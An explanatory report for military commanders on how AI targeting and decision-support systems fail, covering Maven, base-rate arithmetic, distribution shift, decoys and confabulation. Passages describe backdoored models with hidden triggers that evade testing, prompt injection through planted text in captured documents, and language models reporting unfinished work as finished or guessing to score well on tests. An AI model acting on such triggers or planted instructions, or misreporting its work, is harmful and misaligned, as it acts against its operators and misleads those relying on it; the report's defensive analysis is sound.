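# What military commanders need to understand about how AI systems fail

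## How commanders use AI and what supervising it involves

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in imagery, combine intelligence from many sources, propose targets and draft headquarters documents. Much of this software consists of AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend or rank options for a person to accept or reject. That person is usually an officer or someone working for one, and the officer is accountable for the result. Few officers could build such software, but they can learn how it fails, which depends a good deal on the task it is doing.

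A classifier takes an image, a radar return or a sound and assigns it to a category, such as truck, missile launcher or nothing of interest. It can report an object that is not there or mislabel a real one, and an analyst with the same picture and enough time can often catch the mistake. It can also miss an object, which is harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws the analyst's attention to it.

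A data-fusion platform combines the output of many sensors and databases on one map and ranks the results, for instance possible targets by importance or aircraft by how soon they could strike. Even when every calculation is correct, its recommendation can still be wrong if a record it used was out of date. Studying the map more closely does not help, because old and new records may have the same symbol.

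Language models are AI systems trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Staffs use them to summarise reports, write assessments and draft plans. Their wrong answers can read just as smoothly as their right ones, so an officer has to check them against the source documents. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human input between them. An error in the second step can affect ten later steps before anyone reads the result.

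### How a model is trained and what a test score measures

Developers train an AI model on examples instead of writing rules for it, as they would for a conventional program. To make a detector of missile launchers, they collect thousands of images and pay people to mark the launchers in them. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random, so its first answers are useless. A training program compares each answer with the human mark, works out which way to move each number to make the error slightly smaller, moves it a little, and goes on to the next batch of images. After enough rounds, the errors stop shrinking. The result is a set of numbers that worked on those images. Nobody has written down what a launcher is, and the developers often cannot say which features of a picture the answer depends on.

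Developers train language models in much the same way. In the first and longest phase, the correct answer is the next word of an existing text.

Developers then test the model on images they kept out of training. Suppose they kept back 1,000, of which 100 show a launcher. The detector flags 90 of the launchers and also flags 45 of the 900 images without one. It has classified 945 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its developers can truthfully advertise it as "94.5 per cent accurate". But it missed one launcher in ten, and a third of its 135 alarms were false. An officer who hears only the accuracy figure learns little about how likely the next alarm is to be correct. These figures apply to tonight's images only to the extent that those images resemble the test set in sensor, terrain and how often a launcher appears.

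The detector computes a number for each image, say 0.87, and the software draws a box when the number passes a threshold that somebody has set. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer launchers but raise more false alarms. A box on a screen therefore reflects an estimate and someone's choice about which mistake matters more, even though it looks like a fact. A score of 0.87 does not necessarily mean that 87 in 100 such boxes are right, and only a comparison with known cases can show whether it does. A language model also works by estimates. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, and the software selects one. The finished text does not show those probabilities.

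Some questions stay uncertain however good the model is. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, which lack both accurate models and directly observed data. It counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty nobody can eliminate. A forecast of where a missile will land deserves more confidence than a forecast of where its crew will drive afterwards, even if both appear on the same screen.

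### One recommendation in the Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to sort through drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieces together how the platform works from public demonstrations, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents.

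A recommendation starts with a sensor, such as a drone's camera. A computer-vision model, an image classifier, finds an object in the video and puts a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The object then appears on a shared map, along with radar tracks, intercepted signals, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. In 2024 the version that served Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. Once a user selects the object as a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons to hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance, and fuel. The user chooses one, sends the order from the same screen, and watches the effect through the sensors.

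The software is part of a procedure that predates it and involves many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes this procedure, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called the weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. The plans staff turns the database into a war plan, which the operations staff uses to produce orders for the units that fly. Maven shortens at least some of these stages. By the time a commander approves a strike, several other people and several programs have already shaped the options. Some of the material they use is much older than the crisis. Klare (2026), in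 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary US assessment that the maps behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use.

US policy still requires that people select all targets. This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. The term does not cover how long that person has to decide, what evidence they see, or how easily they could refuse. Klare cites Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who fears that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.

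Accounts differ on where the language model fits in this chain. CSIS places it in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, where users ask questions in ordinary English, work with documents they upload and set up assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One regards the language model as an add-on to Maven, whose data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. On this account, the model works as an interface between the other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Klare describes a larger role for the language model, which, once merged in, lets commanders generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists after each damage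 report.

These accounts may be closer than they look. If an officer types a request for the ten most important radar sites, vision models supply the detections and databases supply the positions, but the language model still affects what the request retrieves and how the answer reads. The officer needs to know which component produced the part of the answer a decision depends on, because "there is a radar here" and "this radar matters most" may come from different components and need different checks.

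### Scale, and the models now in use

CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times as many as had been possible before the system. Klare cites a White House count that put the total above 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much reviewing there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work at once and staffs prepare targets long before a war.

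In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an AI-assisted targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover targets, hours and staff, not mistakes. Defense One takes the Minab strike as a sign that targeting now moves faster than people can validate it, but one case is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Neither source gives the rate of wrongly chosen targets before and after Maven, which would help show whether faster targeting has led to more mistakes.

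Maven is also spreading well beyond targeting cells. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands.

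Far more people use GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial language models. It handles sensitive but unclassified material, and people use it mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports the total for early July 2026. In September, an official repeated the 1.7 million figure and said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A claim made that same week put the number at more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures are inconsistent, and the lower one is safer to use. Personnel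 had also built some 100,000 agents on the portal. The Pentagon plans to extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks, so the distinction between office and operational tools will change.

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Maven used to run on Anthropic's Claude. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had completed its move to other models "months ago" and that by September its users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads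 off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact. But Palantir sells the platform, Maven, and Michael said users found Grok much faster than the other two models and liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude. If the models differ that noticeably in speed and quality, they probably differ in their mistakes too. An officer who spent a year learning when to doubt Claude has to learn part of that again, even though Maven looks the same on the screen.

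A presidential order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the office that runs Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office. The new term marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### The decisions that make up supervision

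An officer supervises an AI system by deciding whether to use it, for what, under which conditions, with what checks, and when to stop. Officers can't supervise it by following its calculations, because these run to billions of steps.

Officials sometimes require AI for all staff work instead of deciding case by case. In September, one told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. The rule is a reasonable way to get people to practise, but it also covers products for which a language model is a poor tool. CSET recommends that commanders authorise a decision-support system for a stated time, place and context.

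The purpose needs to be stated because these platforms are so flexible. CSET worries that a system without well-defined uses confuses its operators and makes misuse more likely. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Good results in finding vehicles don't show how well it performs any of these other tasks.

Conditions include the software's settings, which CSET recommends that forces prepare to adapt as circumstances and tolerance for risk change. The detection threshold is an obvious setting to adjust. A unit under missile attack may accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer launchers. When the same unit is picking targets in a city, it has reason to accept more missed targets in order to have fewer false alarms. Someone with authority has to order the change, because the software will otherwise keep using the old threshold.

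Checks take time, and the pace of operations determines how much is available. Suppose a proper review of one target takes 20 minutes and a headquarters has six reviewers, each working a twelve-hour shift. They can review 216 targets a day. A commander who demands 400 a day is in effect deciding that nearly half will get less than a proper review, even if no one has pointed this out. Other checks take less time, such as having an analyst go through a sample of the images in which the detector found nothing, or requiring that every claim in a drafted assessment be traceable to a report that a person has opened.

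Stopping use of a system is the hardest of these decisions to make in the middle of an operation, which is a reason to agree on the grounds beforehand. These could include a new theatre, a replaced model, or a run of errors above some limit, though a limit works only if somebody counts the errors. CSET recommends that units document flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps, that each unit appoint an officer responsible for doing so, and that units using these systems renew their certification regularly. Units also need to know who should receive their reports. Vincent found that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme.

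Different people make these decisions. The operator works at the screen, confirms or rejects individual outputs, and is often the only person who sees the original image. CSET wants examinations and a formal qualification for operators involved in lethal operations. The staff officer, in intelligence, plans or operations, turns outputs into a target list or a plan and decides which outputs need a second source. The commander sets the purpose, pace and acceptable risk, and approves the result. The commander does not control every decision; the department, not a field headquarters, removed Claude from Maven.

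The commander also sees the least of the underlying evidence. An operator's "probably a launcher" can become "launcher" on the staff officer's list and a red symbol on the commander's map, even if no one lies or is careless. A commander can order staff to keep the estimate and its source attached to the label at every level. In a small unit, one captain with a Maven account may be operator, staff and commander at once. The uncertainty is then less likely to be lost in reporting, but no second person is there to raise doubts.

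## Distribution shift and enemy deception

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Armed forces often face it because they seldom choose where they fight next and their enemies have good reason to change their appearance.

To define it exactly, treat every case as a pair: an input, such as an image, and its correct label, such as "launcher". The joint distribution is a full account of how often each possible pair occurs, and distribution shift means that this account differs between training and use. Statisticians write the joint distribution as P(x, y), with x for the input and y for the label, and can break it down in two ways:

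P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

The frequency of an image-label pair is how common the image is, P(x), times how often such an image deserves that label, P(y|x). It is also how common the label is, P(y), times how often an object of that kind looks like that, P(x|y). A change in the inputs changes P(x). A change in the base rate, meaning how common the target is among everything the system examines, changes P(y). A change in the meaning of an input changes P(y|x), so the same picture now deserves a different label.

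### New surroundings and new meanings

Failures caused by changed inputs are the best documented publicly, largely because of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. Maven's early algorithms learned mostly from drone video of deserts. In the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book in *The Economist*, puts their earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70 per cent. In Ukraine the algorithms could not pick out objects in snow. They also could not recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, so staff could not use them to assess battle damage. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA),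 which now runs Maven's imagery work, had not typically trained its models on destroyed equipment.

The sensor can change the input even when the scene stays the same. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a splash of seawater on the lens of a small drone boat's only camera could make an algorithm lose the ship it was tracking.

Camouflage also changes the input. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of seven military vehicle types under foliage, netting and other covers. The pictures are mostly close-up and from ground level, so the vehicle usually stays visible, but the camouflage hides the details that distinguish one type from a similar one. A detector could then correctly report "tank" but confuse a German-built Leopard 2 with a Russian T-90, and so possibly a friend with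 an enemy.

A change in what a picture means is harder to notice, because the picture itself may stay the same. Suppose an enemy begins to carry launchers under the canvas of a common civilian truck. The detector was trained on thousands of pictures of that truck, all correctly labelled "civilian" at the time, so it still labels the truck civilian with a high confidence score. More training on the old pictures would only raise that score.

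Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which coalition troops are driving a Soviet-era T-72 tank and a model classes it as hostile with 89 per cent confidence, because every T-72 in its training data belonged to an adversary. The model may be right that the vehicle is a T-72, but the image often does not show who is driving it. A staff can reduce this risk by having the software report the type of vehicle and using other sources to determine which side it belongs to.

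Developers can retrain an algorithm once they know that conditions have shifted. For Ukraine, they gathered satellite images of Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv and had the companies that supplied the algorithms retrain them. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, then began to recover. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that some of the retraining happened overnight. But training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and nobody can photograph enemy forces in a new place until they arrive. The gap between the training data and the battlefield is therefore likely to be widest in the opening days of a war. The pace of strikes may also be highest then, as it was in Iran, although US forces had had years to collect imagery of that region.

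### Why the software gives no reliable warning

An AI system's confidence does not always fall when the system meets something unfamiliar. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program had done well with data from one sensor. With data from another sensor, at a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, covered the test at the time, and Military Times quotes Simpson as calling the program "confidently wrong". This is one general's account of one experimental program, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but the way classifiers work can produce such gaps.

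A typical classifier gives each category it was trained on a score, scaled so that the scores add up to one. If the only categories are trucks, launchers and empty ground, it has to divide the total among those three even when the picture shows a fishing boat. Training in effect draws boundaries between the categories, and a high score means that an image falls well to one side of a boundary, not that it resembles anything in the training data. An unfamiliar image can be far from every training example and still get a high score because it is also far from every boundary. In Somalia in 2017, early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

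Developers can add a separate check that compares each new image with the training data and raises an alert when the two differ too much. If all the training images came from a desert, the check will probably detect snow. Wherever its threshold is set, though, it will miss some harmful changes and raise alerts over harmless ones. When only the base rate changes, each image looks normal, so the change can be detected only in the statistics of many images, if at all. When a civilian truck becomes a launcher carrier without looking any different, no check on the images can reveal it, so somebody has to learn of it from another source and tell the people who run the system.

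Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample of data a system is trained on. If he is right, larger training sets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

### What an alarm is worth when launchers are rare

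Suppose the launcher detector described earlier is tested on 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. It flags 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. That gives 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 95 per cent of its flags are right.

In the field, perhaps 20 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers. The detector flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the other 980 vehicles, so only 18 of its 67 flags are right, or 27 per cent. It finds the same share of launchers and wrongly flags the same share of other vehicles as before, but there are now far more other vehicles for it to flag. If camouflage also cuts detection from 90 to 60 per cent, the detector flags 12 launchers and the same 49 other vehicles, and 20 per cent of its flags are right.

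| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (the test) | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 (the field) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20, camouflaged | 12 | 49 | 20% |

The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of false alarms, is:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

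The same calculation also works with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies the odds by d ÷ f, here 90 ÷ 5, or 18, which makes them 18 to 49. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds are very low. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, the odds rise 18-fold again to 324 to 49, and the chance of a launcher rises to 87 per cent. This works only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. Running two algorithms on the same picture adds much less evidence, since whatever fooled one may well fool the other.

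The real base rate of a threat can be far from the expected one, as it was for air defence in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army deployed Patriot missile batteries expecting heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel cited by Brookings, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, which it gave as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. Patriot followed written rules and did not learn from examples, but the same arithmetic applies to systems that do. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks.

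Base rates can also help an officer. Manson describes hearing an argument that in a future Pacific war, a mediocre algorithm would be good enough once commercial ships had had time to leave a declared area of sea, because nearly everything still there would belong to the enemy. If 80 per cent of the remaining vessels were hostile, a detector with the same error rates as before would be right in nearly 99 per cent of its flags. But if civilians remain, such as a fishing fleet that has not heard the warning, a larger share of the flags will be wrong, and nothing in the software will show it.

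A unit can measure how often its flags are right with fairly little effort by checking some of them against better evidence. If the detector performs as it did in the balanced test, about 19 of 20 checked flags should be right. At the field base rate, only five or six would be, and the unit would see the difference by the end of the day.

Missed launchers take far more work to find. In the field example, two of the 933 vehicles the detector leaves unflagged are launchers. With camouflage, eight of 939 are. An analyst who checks 100 unflagged vehicles will probably find no launcher in the first case and may well find none in the second, so finding none is only weak evidence that the enemy isn't using camouflage. A commander who wants to know what the system misses has to have a much larger sample checked, or track launchers that other sources find later.

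### What the public figures on Maven measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. In tests, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Performance dropped outside the deserts that dominated the training data. Manson's figures for the Philippines and for Ukraine before retraining were 30 per cent or less.

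These numbers are now dated, and they are hard to interpret. "Identified 60 per cent" appears to describe how many objects the system found, but not how many false alarms it raised, and the same goes for the analysts' 84 per cent. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That share depends heavily on how common the objects Maven was looking for were. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area ten kilometres by ten would yield about 1,000 false detections. Nobody can convert one of these figures into another without knowing what was on the ground.

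The figures of 60 and 84 also make the comparison with people look simpler than it is. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to compare algorithms with people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected that an algorithm can search areas no human team could cover and leave the checking to people. Two cases from her book support that objection. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In the other case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. Maven, tested afterwards on the same video, detected him in less than a second. These are anecdotes, and people remember the successes. But they suggest that people and algorithms miss different things, so using both could work better than using either alone, provided the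 people still look for themselves.

More recent claims do not include numbers. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's public page on its AI work, lists among Maven's achievements better models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but does not specify the terrain, the sensor or the rate of false alarms. The agency has started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, which could in time produce comparable figures. Manson's assessment in June 2026 was less positive. She reported that Maven's developers had collected an enormous number of images of Chinese vessels, and that an algorithm had recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she had also learned of many problems, and said accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

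Researchers outside the programme still treat the task as unsolved. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) calls recognising military vehicles a considerable challenge because most available models were trained on civilian images. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, though so little data is public that this doesn't show the claim is false. An officer with access to the system can ask for data the public doesn't have, such as the detection and false-alarm rates for a particular sensor, terrain and time of year.

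### When the enemy creates the shift

Mistakes caused by snow may help either side, but an enemy who knows roughly what an AI system has learned can cause the mistakes that help him most.

Decoys are the oldest method. A good dummy launcher is a case of changed meaning, because a picture that used to deserve the label "launcher" may now show a dummy. Suppose the 1,000 vehicles in the field example include 20 real launchers and 40 dummies that the detector flags as often as the real ones. It flags 18 launchers, 36 dummies and 47 other vehicles, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 27 to 18 per cent. The larger harm is that a second look at the same kind of image would remove most of the ordinary false alarms but not the dummies. To tell dummies from real launchers, a staff needs evidence of something the dummies lack.

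Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, cites public reporting on large Chinese army exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons. One side lost about half its forces. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, concedes that the details are limited. His second-hand account does not give the number of decoys or establish whether software or people chose the targets. It supports the conclusion that China's army practises this kind of deception, but it does not show that AI targeting is easier to fool than human targeting. Decoys fooled people long before AI was used for targeting. AI does extend the reach of a successful trick, because a decoy that works against one copy of a model will probably work against every copy.

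An enemy can also change the appearance of what he wants to hide. Talbert played on the enemy side in a US exercise where an AI system watched a hotel's surveillance cameras. A man on the other team left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system did not match him, so it moved that camera's feed below others in its list. An analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The ranking had made the mistake harder to catch because it drew attention away from the feed that showed him leaving. Talbert presents the episode as an illustration, not as proof.

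Laboratory results are more dramatic. Ordinary camouflage is meant to fool the human eye, while adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern computed to fool a detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested such patterns on a vehicle in several kinds of weather against YOLOv3, an older detector. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The score averaged about 90 for the plain vehicle and about 3 for the vehicle with the new pattern. Five earlier patterns had left it between 22 and 87. The effect differed considerably between types of detector, so the YOLOv3 result can't be used to predict how a current military system would perform. But it does show that a detector's good record against ordinary vehicles is weak evidence that it will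 detect a vehicle painted to defeat it.

Other attacks start before the system reaches the field. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the training data so that the model learns errors that are hard to find afterwards. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also describes hidden triggers, where someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but acts against its operators' intent when a particular condition appears. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, because the behaviour won't appear unless the test set includes the trigger. The memo warns that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke failures. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo reports no case from a military operation.

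An enemy may be able to influence training data without breaking into any system. One defence official told Manson that the United States watches China's armed forces "all the time…to get AI training data". Forces that know they are being photographed can choose what to show, and could keep distinctive equipment covered until a war begins. Labels can also be wrong without any enemy involvement. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the US services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. If errors like these get past the people checking the data, errors planted by a careful saboteur might too.

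Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A model receives the user's instructions and the document it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot always tell which parts are instructions. A sentence planted in a web page or a captured file can therefore act as an instruction, for example to leave a certain unit out of the summary. Its author can place it where only software will read it, so a human reader may never notice it. Enemy text does reach these systems. Project Maven worked on translating and analysing captured material, and the Maven platform can take in social media posts.

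If a model that only writes summaries is deceived, it may produce a misleading summary, and someone who opens the original documents may notice what is missing. An agent can do more harm because it may also be able to send messages or alter records. A sensible precaution is to withhold those abilities from any agent that reads outside material, or to require a person to approve each use.

### When the record is out of date

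An outdated database can put the same wrong symbol on a commander's map without any distribution shift. Suppose a record lists a building as a barracks, but the troops left eight years ago and the building is now a clinic. A program that ranks military sites would propose the clinic as a target while working as designed, because the record is false. By contrast, when a detector labels a rock as a building, the image is accurate and the error is in the model's classification.

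Investigators can often tell a data fault from a fault in the model or the rules by correcting the record and running the program again. If the clinic drops off the list, the data was at fault, and if it stays, something is wrong with the model or the rules. The repair depends on the cause, because retraining a detector won't fix an outdated database, nor will correcting the database help a detector that fails in snow.

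Outdated information can be in the model itself as well as in the database. A language model's training text ends at some date, so the model may describe an enemy's forces as they were two years ago, even after the database beside it has been corrected. A single strike can also involve several faults. The school in Minab had stood inside a military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. But officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon review blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old data, Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

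More software may help people find outdated records, though it cannot make those records accurate. Some targeting experts want an automated check that compares target databases with public services such as Google Maps and sends any conflict to a person for review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*. This check would catch the clinic if the public map showed it, but it would miss a building if the public map was also out of date because the change in use was recent or the place was remote.

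## Confabulation in language models

Confabulation is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. People more often call it hallucination, though it doesn't involve perception. For example, a model can put a false location into a staff document even when every record it worked from was correct.

Suppose a language model's summary says "3rd Battalion is at the quarry", but the battalion is somewhere else. If nothing in the source material suggests the quarry, the model has confabulated the location. Unlike a lie, confabulation requires no intent to mislead, because the same process produces the model's true and false sentences. If a scout mistakenly reported the battalion at the quarry, the model has accurately summarised a false report, which the staff needs to correct. If the reports only describe fuel trucks heading for the quarry, the model has presented an inference as a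 report. The inference may be reasonable, but the summary needs to mention the trucks and say "probably". The sentence reads the same in all three cases, so somebody has to check the sources to find out which one occurred.

Models also make false statements because a user seems to want them, or report unfinished work as finished, but those errors have additional causes in training.

### Why models guess

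In the first phase of training, a model learns to continue text plausibly. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur millions of times. Many facts follow no pattern, so knowing ten thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. A battalion's position last Tuesday is much the same kind of fact. The model still learns what a sentence stating a birthday looks like, so it can easily produce one with the wrong date.

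Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument for why language models make false statements. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of misjudgements, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Where facts have no pattern, the model often misjudges statements and so must also often write false ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an earlier version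 of that result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The proof covers models that have completed only the first phase of training. It doesn't show that confabulation is inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never confabulate. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce false statements, and Kalai and colleagues blame the industry's tests for the limited success of this training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A student taking such a test should guess when unsure, and training a model to score well on it teaches the model to guess too.

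They propose a penalty, stated in the instructions. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, then on average an answer earns:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t, meaning the chance of being right must exceed the threshold. With t at 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point. At 0.75 it loses 3, and at 0.9 it loses 9. Ordinary tests set t at zero, so a mistake loses nothing and even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right raises the expected score.

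Guesses on such tests also tend to be specific, because a vague answer like "some time in autumn" can't earn the point that "30 September" might. An eight-figure grid reference in a model's answer is therefore no evidence that the model had a source for it.

The scoring argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much confabulation the scoring causes. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that attributes part of the problem to tests. Still, if incentives matter this much, developers should be able to build models that guess far less, and some now have.

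### How often leading models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this tendency that they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions, each with a short, exact answer such as a name or a number. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

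The company's "hallucination rate" leaves out every question the model got right, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* sets out:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

One measure of confabulation is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

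None of these numbers is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 20. It makes about 12 confident errors and declines, or partly answers, the remaining 8. Another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), calculates one of its hallucination rates as a share of the responses in which the model didn't abstain, which would give the same model a rate of about 13 per cent. If the questions were harder and the model knew only 40 of the 100 answers, the 59 per cent would mean about 35 errors.

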